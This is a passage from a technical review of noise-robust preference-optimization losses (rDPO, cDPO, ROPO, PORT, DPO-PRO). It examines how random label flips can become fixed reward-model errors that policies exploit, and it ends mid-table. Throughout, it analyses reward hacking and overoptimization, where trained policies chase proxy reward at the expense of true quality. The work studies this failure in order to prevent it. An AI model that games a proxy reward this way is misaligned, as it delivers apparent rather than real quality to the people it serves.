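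If the policy is instead large enough to fit each pair separately, nothing offsets the floor on rDPO's weight. The rDPO loss then falls without limit as the margin grows, for mislabelled pairs as well as correct ones. DPO's loss also has no finite optimum, but its weight approaches zero. At a log-ratio margin of 50 with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight is below 0.007 and rDPO's is still 0.13. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, but answer that correct labels outnumber flipped ones.

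Overestimating the flip rate can also make the margin keep growing, even with unlimited data. If the recorded labels for a pair favour one response with probability $\tilde p$, rDPO with an assumed flip rate $\hat\varepsilon$ pushes the margin $m$ toward $\sigma(m) = (\tilde p - \hat\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. If the true flip rate is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, a clean preference of 95% gives a target of 110%, which no margin can reach.

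The margin can grow with little increase in KL divergence, because KL averages over the responses that the trained policy produces, and lowering the probability of an already rare rejected response adds very little to it. Still, at the same $\beta$ and the same number of steps, cDPO should usually stay closer to the reference policy than DPO, and rDPO should usually move further away. cDPO is therefore something like early stopping. It may avoid part of the fall in the true objective without improving the proxy reward, but it may also stop before the peak. rDPO can learn a more accurate reward and then optimize it further, going past the peak if errors remain.

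### What the estimation bound covers

The bound on rDPO's error from the previous section concerns the learned parameters of log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features apart from normalization. In full, it is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\beta(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ and $n$ are again the numbers of parameters and pairs, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the slope of the sigmoid over the margins that the policy can reach. The sample cost is still $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, or 2.8 times as many pairs as with clean labels at a flip rate of 20%, compared with 25 times at 40%.

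Two conditions limit what this means for drift. The proof assumes an upper limit on the policy's scores, and therefore on its margins, which excludes the runaway case. Loosening that limit quickly weakens the guarantee. If the limit is just high enough to allow a log-ratio margin of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is about 0.012, compared with 0.25 near zero margin, and the bound is about 20 times larger. The proof also assumes linearity. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues extend the theorem to neural policies, but the bound then contains a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Both versions describe the policy that minimizes the loss, so they do not show how true reward changes during training.

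### The 2024 experiments

In their main experiment, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small model by 2024 standards, to continue IMDb movie reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The model wrote four continuations for each opening, which make six pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the preference labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs.

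After 1,000 steps, mean reward was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.90 with SLiC (a hinge loss), 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with IPO (a squared loss). The researchers also trained separate reward models on the same data and then optimized policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Mean reward was then 0.94 when the reward model used rDPO's correction, 0.87 with cDPO's smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. Smoothing therefore lowered reward in direct training but raised it when policies were trained with a separate reward model.

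These results show that rDPO can recover quality lost to random label flips. They are much weaker evidence about overoptimization, because the paper reports reward by training step and not by KL divergence. Also, DPO on clean labels scored 0.99 at every checkpoint from step 200 to step 1,000, so there was no decline for rDPO to prevent. Apparently, a policy can be optimized this far for positive sentiment without losing true reward, and extra drift on such a task may even increase it.

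The same paper includes a test on Anthropic's dialogue data with no added flips. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. The researchers chose the assumed flip rate of 10% because it worked best for rDPO and used the same value for cDPO, which probably favours rDPO somewhat.

Later papers, including *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) and *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used these losses as baselines, with mixed results. All rows below except the last are from experiments with 40% of the labels flipped.

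| Task and policy | Measure | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, GPT-2-large | Mean reward | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | Ray Chowdhury and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback, Mistral-7B | Win rate, % | 82.7 | 58.9 | 83.2 | Liang and colleagues |
| Reddit summaries, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, % | 35.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 | Liang and colleagues |
| Anthropic dialogue, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate, % | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.7 | Nishimori and colleagues |
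| UltraFeedback, Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate, % | 55.5 | 54.4 | 55.2 | Nishimori and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm, Llama-2-7B, 30% flips | Gold reward | 2.66 | 3.18 | 3.30 | Zhu and colleagues |

Nishimori and colleagues gave rDPO the true flip rate, and it still did no better than DPO. This may be because they trained for a single pass, which gave the model little chance to memorize individual wrong labels. DPO lost only about five points when the flip rate rose from zero to 40%, so rDPO had little to recover.

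### Bounded and symmetric losses

A symmetric loss is one for which $\ell(m) + \ell(-m)$ is a constant $K$. Its average over flips is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon K,$$

which is the clean loss, rescaled and shifted. Any flip rate below one half leaves the best policy unchanged, and the developer doesn't need to know the rate. DPO's loss is not symmetric, but the sigmoid loss $\sigma(-m)$ is, with $K = 1$. (cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 50% is also immune to flips, but only because it then treats both labels alike and learns nothing from them.)

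The sigmoid loss preserves the order of responses but not the sizes of their rewards. Liang and colleagues prove that its optimal preference probability is one whenever the clean probability exceeds one half, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same target, which requires an infinite margin. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough to make the optimal policy better than the reference policy if the data cover all pairs. This result does not rule out overoptimization, because a policy's score on the true objective can peak and then lose most of its gains while staying above the reference policy's score.

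In practice, training ends long before the margin gets very large. The sigmoid loss has gradient weight $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is greatest when the margin $m$ is zero and approaches zero as $m$ becomes large in either direction. The weight shrinks about as fast as DPO's on pairs that the policy already ranks in line with their labels. It also shrinks when the policy ranks a pair firmly against its label, whereas DPO's weight approaches one. This protects the policy from flipped labels, but correct labels also have little effect where the policy is confidently wrong.

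ROPO (robust preference optimization) mixes the two losses, weighting the sigmoid loss 14 times as heavily as DPO's in the main experiments. At a margin of −4, its gradient weight is 0.31, compared with 0.98 for DPO. Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In one test on Reddit summaries, mislabelled pairs made up 60% of those with the highest ROPO loss, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO loss. ROPO then samples new responses to the prompts from the dropped pairs, labels them as worse than the original responses, and adds the new pairs with the lowest loss to the dataset.

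Liang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the labels at random in three datasets and measured win rates, with GPT-4 as the judge. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the paper separates the components:

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO's loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Full ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

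In this table, the loss accounts for most of the gain at both flip rates, although the paper calls filtering the most effective component. Using the loss alone lowers performance by 1.4 points when no flips are added.

The paper's results by training epoch come closer than its other tests to showing overoptimization. On Reddit summaries with 20% flips, the win rate of Mistral-7B under DPO fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. For Llama-2-7B without added flips, DPO improved from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two. Random flips may therefore worsen the decline under longer training, and a robust method may delay it. The comparison would be stronger if the paper plotted win rate against KL, because ROPO also changes the training data during training. ROPO still beat DPO on the summaries by 16 points with no added flips, so the difference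 cannot be entirely due to the injected noise.

Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses alone, again with random flips. On UltraFeedback at a 40% flip rate, the sigmoid loss had a win rate of 60.7%, compared with 55.5% for DPO. It also had a higher win rate without flips, at 63.3% compared with 60.3%. They also ran an experiment on images of handwritten digits, where larger digits have larger rewards, but measured only the reward model's accuracy. At a 40% flip rate, accuracy was 69% with the sigmoid loss and 58% with the logistic loss that DPO uses. None of these results shows how true reward changes with optimization pressure.

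wDPO limits the influence of bad labels more bluntly, by capping extreme losses. Zhu and colleagues list it among the methods that treat each response as a unit. Under a hard cap, a pair whose loss exceeds the limit has no gradient. Like the sigmoid loss, a hard cap suppresses the training signal from both mislabelled pairs and correctly labelled ones that the policy strongly contradicts.

### Weights for individual tokens

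PORT (preference optimization via robust token-level reweighting) gives different weights to different parts of a response. Its rationale is that a rejected answer may contain sound steps and a preferred one may contain mistakes, so a wrong label does not make every token misleading. The margin in DPO is a sum of log-ratios over tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and PORT multiplies each term by a weight:

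$$w_t = \gamma\,\exp\!\big(-\rho\,(F_{l,t} - F_{w,t})\big).$$

Here $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ are the percentile ranks of the probabilities that the policy assigns to the $t$-th tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, relative to all tokens in the batch, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. PORT lowers the weight when the policy assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one, which is treated as a sign that the label is wrong.

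The formula replaces a theoretical weight that depends on unknown flip rates and on gradient norms that take a lot of computation. The formula's correlation with a noise-weighted gradient norm was 0.45 in the paper's check. Zhu and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition for reweighting to reduce the error in the gradient. Under symmetric noise, the condition fails at the start of training, when reweighting would remove more signal than noise, and holds only after the policy has separated most of the clean pairs.

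The chosen constants were $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$. Since percentile ranks lie between zero and one, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02. So PORT enlarges every term of the margin, much as raising $\beta$ by about half would, and varies the weights modestly around that level. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference, so part of PORT's advantage could come from reduced drift. A comparison with DPO at a similarly higher $\beta$ would help test this.

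In the main test, the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels in AlpacaFarm, an instruction dataset. A large preference model supplied the gold reward, with the initial model's average set to zero. With Llama-2-7B, PORT reached 3.82, compared with 2.66 for DPO and 3.68 for SamS, a method that selects training samples. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the researchers varied the flip rate from 20% to 40% and also tried labels with Bradley-Terry randomness. They call this second kind of noise systematic, but it makes labels less reliable when two responses are similar in quality, without favouring any property of the responses. The main results include final gold rewards, win rates and safety rates, but not the KL divergence at which each policy ended.

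### Guarding against a set of label distributions

Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst average loss over every distribution within some distance of the observed data. Dr. DPO applies this to the distribution of preference pairs, in effect giving each pair a single weight. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) object in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that such a method may guard against very unlikely prompts and responses. Their alternative, DPO-PRO, varies only the labels.

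DPO-PRO starts from a soft label $q$, an estimate of the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$, which might come from several annotators or repeated queries to an AI judge. It considers every probability $p$ with $(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$ and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. Because a pair's two possible losses differ by the margin $m$, the worst-case $p$ is as far as allowed towards the response that the policy ranks lower. Unless $p$ is clipped at zero or one, this adds $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$ to DPO's loss. Like cDPO, DPO-PRO therefore penalises the margin, but its penalty is largest when $q$ is one half and disappears when $q$ is zero or one. With ordinary yes-or-no labels, DPO-PRO is the same as DPO unless the developer smooths the labels first.

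The penalty also limits how far the policy separates the two responses. At $\rho = 0.1$, a soft preference between about 35% and 65% leaves the optimal margin at zero, so the loss does not push the policy to separate them. A 90% preference gives a margin of 1.4 instead of 2.2. DPO-PRO learns less from labels that look uncertain, whatever the cause, but it does not correct flipped labels.

Kim and colleagues mixed each preference probability with its opposite, in proportions of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. A proportion of 0.3 weakens every preference, and one of 0.6 reverses it. They trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback and scored its responses with the reward model that had defined the clean preferences. The table shows the average score for two settings of $\rho$:

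| Method | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 877 | 729 | 400 |
| Dr. DPO | 898 | 754 | 419 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 924 | 713 | 447 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 781 | 656 | 499 |

The paper's text claims that DPO-PRO wins by this measure at every noise level, but both DPO and Dr. DPO score higher at 0.3. DPO-PRO's clearest lead is at 0.6, where most labels are wrong and a method gains by learning less from them. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, DPO beat DPO-PRO without noise, 43.8% to 43.2% at its best setting.

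In a second task, Llama-3-8B wrote reward functions for allocating phone calls in a maternal-health programme. Without noise, plain DPO did best, with a win rate of 55% against 40% for Dr. DPO and 35% for DPO-PRO. At a noise level of 0.3, DPO-PRO led with 64%, against 45% for DPO. DPO-PRO's win rate was almost 30 points higher with noise than without it. Robustness would explain a smaller loss but not a gain, so these figures probably include a good deal of variation between runs.

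### What the papers measured

The main results of these papers do not plot true reward against KL divergence.

| Paper | Errors injected | Main measures | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues | Random flips, 40% | Classifier's reward; win rate | Every 200 steps for reward in direct training; otherwise final |
| Liang and colleagues | Random flips, 20% and 40% | Win rate | Final; by epoch on one dataset |
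| Nishimori and colleagues | Random flips, up to 40% | Win rate; reward accuracy | Final |
| Kim and colleagues | Uniform mixing with the opposite preference, 0.3 and 0.6 | Reward-model score; win rate | Final |
| Zhu and colleagues | Random flips, 20–40%; Bradley-Terry randomness | Gold reward; win rate; safety rate | Final |

Final scores are especially hard to interpret because the losses move the policy at different rates. After 1,000 steps, a policy trained with cDPO may not have reached its peak true reward, while one trained with rDPO has already passed its own. Or both may still be improving, with rDPO ahead because it moves faster. Training with each loss at several values of $\beta$ and recording KL and true reward throughout would distinguish these cases.

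## How random label noise turns into exploitable reward error

The best argument for using noise-robust losses against overoptimization is that random label flips can become fixed errors in the reward model. The flips occur at random, but the dataset then stays the same, as does the reward model that developers fit to it. If several flips happen to favour a mediocre response, the model overrates that response, and probably similar ones, every time it scores them. Fresh noise in each score would largely cancel over many training updates, but fixed errors persist, and a policy that tries thousands of responses can find the ones the model overrates.

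The size of these errors depends on the number of labels. Suppose that annotators compare each response $k$ times with a reference response of similar quality, and that the model estimates every response's reward separately. The share of comparisons that a response wins then has a standard error of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. Near an even split, one point of reward changes that share by about $(1-2\varepsilon)/4$, so the standard error of the reward, once corrected for the flips, is roughly

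$$\frac{2}{(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{k}}.$$

With 16 labels per response, the error is 0.5 points without flips and 1 point at a flip rate of 25%. Clean labels also produce errors, and flips enlarge them by the same factor that increases the number of samples rDPO needs.

### Selecting the best of a hundred

Suppose the quality of sampled responses follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model adds independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so best-of-100 sampling raises the proxy reward by an average of $2.51\sqrt{1+s^2}$. True quality rises by only $2.51/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ on average, because responses with a given proxy reward have an average quality equal to that reward divided by $1+s^2$.

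With an error of 1, the proxy gain is about 3.5 and the true gain 1.8. With an error of 0.5, the proxy gain is only 2.8, but the true gain is 2.2. Getting rid of a 25% flip rate would therefore raise the true gain by about a quarter. The same formulas give the gains for other sample sizes:

| Responses sampled | KL divergence | Proxy gain, error 1 | True gain, error 1 | Proxy gain, error 0.5 | True gain, error 0.5 |
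|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

In this example, true reward rises more slowly when the error is larger, but it never falls. At an error of 1, only half of the proxy gain is real, however many responses we sample. In the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to best-of-$n$ sampling, $d(a - bd)$, the error lowers $a$ and leaves $b$ at zero. Cleaner labels would give a better policy here, but there is no decline for them to prevent.

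A noise-robust loss doesn't automatically deliver the larger gain either. When the model estimates each response's reward separately, the ordinary loss and rDPO's correction both rank responses by the share of comparisons they won. The correction only widens the gaps between rewards, so best-of-100 sampling picks the same response under either loss. The errors shrink if annotators supply more labels or if the model pools evidence from similar responses, and the choice of loss can affect this pooling. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that contradict the current ranking, so a large model may memorize flipped labels instead of averaging over them. A loss that discourages this memorization could leave smaller fixed errors.

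### What makes true reward fall

A few very large errors can make the true gain decline as the number of responses to choose from grows. Suppose the reward model scores most responses exactly right but overrates one in 1,000 by ten points, whatever its quality. With 150 responses, there is an 86% chance that none is overrated, and the true gain peaks at about 2.3. With 1,000 responses, at least one is usually overrated, and the reward model always ranks an overrated response first, so the true gain drops to 1.4.

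*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty does not protect the true objective if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that errors above $T$ occur with probability $T^{-2}$, and that a policy moves a share $q$ of its probability onto such responses. This raises the proxy reward by at least about $qT$ and the KL divergence by at most $q\log(qT^2)$. With $T = 10{,}000$ and $q = 0.01$, the proxy reward rises by 100 points for less than 0.14 nats of divergence, and 99% of the policy's behaviour is unchanged. With a larger $T$ and a smaller $q$, the gain can be larger and the divergence smaller. Under a normal distribution, the probability of an error above $T$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-T^2/2}$, so the divergence grows faster than the gain as $T$ increases.

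True reward can also fall if the error depends on quality. Suppose the amount of detail $z$ in a response follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model gives the response a score of $z$. If the response's true quality is $z - z^2/4$, detail helps up to $z = 2$ and then hurts. Average quality peaks around best-of-30, and by best-of-1,000 it has lost about 30% of its gain. Symmetric flips favour neither more detail nor less, so they create this kind of error only by chance.

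In a proof, Aouad and colleagues show that if the proxy reward of every response equals its expected true reward given the data, then any policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected true reward, so raising one raises the other. To meet this condition, a reward model must pull its estimates towards the average, and pull hardest where it has the fewest labels. In the normal example, that means dividing every score by $1+s^2$. The equality also depends on correct assumptions about how annotators err, so it would fail if they had an unrecognized bias.

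### Lucky wins in thin data

An average over many random labels has a nearly normal error, so large errors are rare. This does not hold for a response that appears in only one pair. If that response wins, the logistic loss keeps falling as its reward rises, so no finite reward minimizes the loss.

Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking that follow from random label noise. In Type I, a poor response is preferred by chance, and training shifts the policy towards it. In Type II, a good response is rejected by chance, and training makes it less likely even though the initial model correctly gave it a high probability.

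They prove that both can happen with only three possible responses and rewards between zero and one. In their example of a lucky win, the data cover the best response well, while a poor response appears in a single comparison. The poor response wins that comparison with probability 27% even if its reward is one point lower. For any dataset of at least two pairs, they show there are cases in which DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO without a reference policy) end up more than 0.15 below the best available policy with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%. Unlucky losses can lower the reward by more than 0.1 with the same probability, even when the initial model was already the best available.

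The theorems assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the failure they describe does not require flipped labels. A flip rate of 20% would raise the poor response's chance of winning from 27% to 36%. Flips therefore make this failure more common, but correcting for them on average does not help with the one pair that matters. rDPO pushes harder on that pair than DPO does, and cDPO limits its margin just as it would if hundreds of similar examples supported it. A KL penalty isn't enough either, because the damage can occur while the policy is still close to the initial model, as Rashidinejad and Tian point out.

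Their remedy, POWER-DL, combines POWER with dynamic labels. POWER addresses lucky wins by combining a weighted entropy term with a cautious form of reward maximization, and it comes with a guarantee that the policy can compete with the best one that the data cover well. Dynamic labels address unlucky losses by adjusting the preference labels during training until untrustworthy pairs have almost no gradient. POWER-DL beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges responses. Those gains are in final performance, so they are better evidence that the method works than that the explanation behind it is correct.

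### Experiments with 25% label noise

In 2023, two research groups tested whether label noise changes the shape of the overoptimization curve. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates human annotators with language models. Its training labels came from 13 simulated annotators, made from three models and various prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of them. They then optimized policies based on LLaMA 7B with PPO, best-of-$n$ sampling and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-$n$ outputs.

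With human labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the learned reward increased. The same happened with the noisy simulated annotators, but not with a single GPT-4 annotator that had almost no randomness. Dubois and colleagues suggested that variable labels make the reward model worse, and that this partly explains the strong overoptimization with human annotators.

But the conditions differed in more than noise. The pool combined the tastes of 13 annotators instead of one, and the single annotator also judged the policies trained on its own labels. If a policy exploited some quirk of that annotator, it would have scored higher for doing so. In a finer comparison, the paper reports that overoptimization was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the flips, and that it "also seems present" with flips alone. This is tentative evidence that the pool of annotators isn't the whole explanation.

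People also judged policies from both conditions, which removes the problem of the changing judge. PPO reached a win rate of 50% with the single annotator's labels and 43% with the noisy ones, compared with 44% for the initial model. So the noisy labels produced a worse policy, as judged by people. Because the test compared only one chosen checkpoint from each condition, it cannot show which policy would have declined faster.

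Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, isolated the effect of flipped labels better. They repeated the gold-reward experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each proxy for five passes over 46,000 pairs, with either all labels correct or 25% flipped.

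They also trained ensembles of five proxies on identical data, varying only the random seed, and combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower the reward of responses whose scores differ across the proxies.

In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, averaging overoptimized when 25% of labels were flipped but not when labels were clean. The two pessimistic methods did not overoptimize in either condition. Ensembles improved final gold scores over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flips. Because only the labels changed, the averaging result is the clearest evidence here that random flips can cause a decline in gold score that would not otherwise appear within the same range of optimization.

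It also fits the idea that flipped labels become fixed errors. If each proxy's error has a part that comes from its seed and a part that comes from the labels, averaging five proxies divides the variance of the seed part by five but leaves the label part unchanged, because all five were trained on the same flipped labels. Pessimism works better if the proxies' scores also differ on the responses they overrate, which is plausible for responses unlike the training data.

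With PPO and no KL penalty, the pessimistic methods only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. For a single proxy trained on noisy labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably. These runs show that flipped labels can do harm and that pessimism can limit it. None of them used a noise-robust loss, so they leave open whether correcting the loss would have the same effect.

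### A Bayesian reward model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds uncertainty into a single reward model. The model describes each response by a list of non-negative features and multiplies these by weights that all responses share. It treats both features and weights as uncertain, with priors that push most of them towards zero, which is meant to stop weakly supported features from contributing much to the reward.

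The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels at random and measured how often each reward model agreed with held-out preferences. The table shows this accuracy, in percent, for Gemma-2B on Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the training pairs. Label smoothing is the reward-model version of cDPO.

| Reward model | 40,000 pairs, no added flips | 40,000 pairs, 25% flips | 400,000 pairs, no added flips | 400,000 pairs, 25% flips |
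|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 68.8 | 66.0 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 65.7 | 71.5 | 68.5 |
| Bayesian non-negative | 74.2 | 71.8 | 77.0 | 74.4 |

The Bayesian model was about five points more accurate than the ordinary one in every column, but flips lowered its accuracy by two to three points, nearly as much as they lowered the ordinary model's. Most of its advantage on this test therefore has little to do with random noise. Label smoothing did not help here, although with 40,000 noisy pairs it scored 65.8% on another benchmark, RewardBench, compared with 61.1% for the ordinary loss. The ordinary model was slightly more accurate with 400,000 noisy pairs than with 40,000 pairs and no added flips, as we would expect if random errors average out.

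Duan and colleagues also ran a best-of-$n$ test with a gold reward model, sampling up to 405 responses. With Gemma-2-2B, the responses selected by the ordinary reward model had the highest proxy scores of the models compared but the lowest gold scores. The Bayesian model's scores stayed in line with the gold reward. The paper does not report adding label flips in this test, so the result links the method to less overoptimization but does not connect that improvement to label noise.

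### Noisy labels in larger datasets

Aouad and colleagues give less reason to blame random noise. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 separate pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noiseless condition, labels always favour the response with the higher gold reward. In the noisy condition, which covers only the two smaller proxies, they drew labels with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. They trained each proxy for one pass over its data, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

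The researchers found that the highest average gold reward each proxy reached grows with the number of comparisons $M$ roughly as $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, this formula explains 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it explains 98.9% and 96.3%, respectively. The exact form is less certain for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, because $\log M$ fits about as well as its square root.

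A good fit in both conditions means that the peaks grow according to the same formula, but their heights can differ because each condition has its own $a$ and $b$. The fit uses only the maximum of each curve, so it doesn't distinguish a proxy whose gold reward collapsed after the peak from one whose gold reward levelled off.

The theory behind the formula treats the gold rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. For a policy with at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, the average true gain $\Delta$ satisfies

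$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The two terms under the square root come from separate arguments. With $K$ nats, a policy can do little better than pick the best of about $e^K$ random responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws averages at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The data set a second limit. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give no information about any other response, so the policy cannot do better than the best of these relevant responses.

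This bound does not depend on the amount of noise because it applies even to a policy that knows the exact reward of every response in the data, and noisy labels cannot provide more information than that. The bound would therefore hold however much noise harmed the policy, so the absence of a noise term is weaker evidence of robustness than it may seem.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come close to the bound with noisy labels if the dataset is large enough. They compare every pair in a set of $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and rank each response by its share of wins, so random errors average out. If the noise scale equals $\sigma$, their upper limit on the reward lost to noise drops below one standard deviation only at around $10^{70}$ comparisons. The actual loss is surely far smaller, but the theorem does not establish that noise is harmless in datasets of realistic size.

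The formula suggests why noise might lower the peak only slightly. When two responses are almost equally preferred, a 25% flip rate makes each label about a quarter as informative, so 300,000 noisy comparisons are equivalent to roughly 75,000 clean ones. If flips had no other effect, $\sqrt{\log M}$ would fall by only 6%, compared with 11% when starting from 600 comparisons. Random noise should therefore matter most when preference data are scarce.

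This calculation assumes uniform flips, which the experiment did not use. Under Bradley-Terry randomness, reversals are more common between responses of similar quality. A response that leads by three points loses 5% of the labels, compared with 25% when a quarter of otherwise correct labels are flipped. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators in the same way and calls this more realistic than uniform flips, citing psychological research on how people compare similar things. This kind of noise is also less harmful, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses sacrifices little quality.

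### Whether noise is necessary, sufficient or aggravating

Overoptimization can occur without random label noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed a clear fall in the gold reward even when the labels always matched it. AlpacaFarm found no fall with a single GPT-4 annotator, but this is not counterevidence because the judge shared that annotator's preferences.

Noise is also not sufficient by itself, as the example with independent normal errors shows. For the true objective to fall, something must also let a few errors grow large, as thin coverage can, or make the errors depend on quality. Under such conditions, label flips can determine whether the true objective falls, as they did for the averaged ensembles. Random noise therefore seems best described as an aggravating factor whose importance depends on the dataset and on how long the reward model trains.

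| Experiment | Comparisons | Change in the labels | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 10,000 | 25% flips, plus a different pool of annotators and a different judge | Win rate falls with the noisy pool but not with the single annotator |
| Coste and colleagues | 46,000 | 25% flips | Averaged ensembles overoptimize only with flips |
| Aouad and colleagues | 600 to 300,000 | Bradley-Terry draws; 33.6% of labels differ | Peak gold reward grows in much the same way |

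The last two findings are compatible. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies for five passes over a fixed set of flipped labels, so the proxies could memorize individual mistakes, some of which ranked a much worse response above a better one. Aouad and colleagues trained theirs on each label once, and most of the reversed labels compared responses of similar quality. Also, one finding concerns the fall in gold reward after its peak, and the other concerns the height of the peak. To separate these explanations, researchers could add uniform flips to the larger experiment, train proxies for one pass and for five, with and without a noise-robust loss, and plot gold reward well beyond the peak.

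## Why a symmetric correction leaves a systematic bias in place

Random flips can turn into errors that a policy exploits, so a loss that corrects for flips may reduce overoptimization in some datasets. Annotators who lean towards long or flattering answers cause a different problem, which this correction does not solve. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ multiply every preference probability's distance from one half by $1-2\varepsilon$. With enough data, rDPO divides that distance by the same number.
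2. A systematic bias moves probability towards whichever response has more of the favoured property. It can make an even split uneven, and it can reverse a preference.
3. Dividing the distance from one half by a positive number leaves an even split even and keeps every other preference on the same side.

It follows that rDPO cannot undo the bias. Suppose annotators lean towards property $f$ with strength $b$, and flips then reverse some of their labels. In the notation used earlier, rDPO learns

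$$\frac{\tilde p-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \sigma\big(\Delta + b\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big),$$

which is exactly what the biased annotators preferred before the flips.

This is compatible with the theorem that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove, which bounds the distance between the learned parameters and the parameters behind the unflipped preferences. If those preferences are biased, more data brings the learned parameters closer to the biased ones. They also propose tuning the assumed flip rate by cross-validation, but held-out labels from the same annotators share the bias, so cross-validation wouldn't reveal it.

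DPO, cDPO and the sigmoid loss share rDPO's problem, because they depend on a pair only through its margin and its recorded label. If a response wins 43% of its comparisons with another, each loss's optimal margin for that pair is the same whether the response lost the other 57% on quality or on length.

### A short answer against a long one

Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 1 point, but the annotators' preference for length adds 1.5 points to the long one. The short answer then seems half a point worse to them, and they choose it 38% of the time. Random flips reverse 20% of the labels, which raises its share to 43%. The table compares this pair with two equally long answers, one of which is better by 1 point. It shows what a model learns under each loss at $\beta = 0.1$, given unlimited data and the correct flip rate.

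| | Lead of the short answer | Its odds against the long one change by a factor of | Lead of the better answer, equal lengths | Its odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
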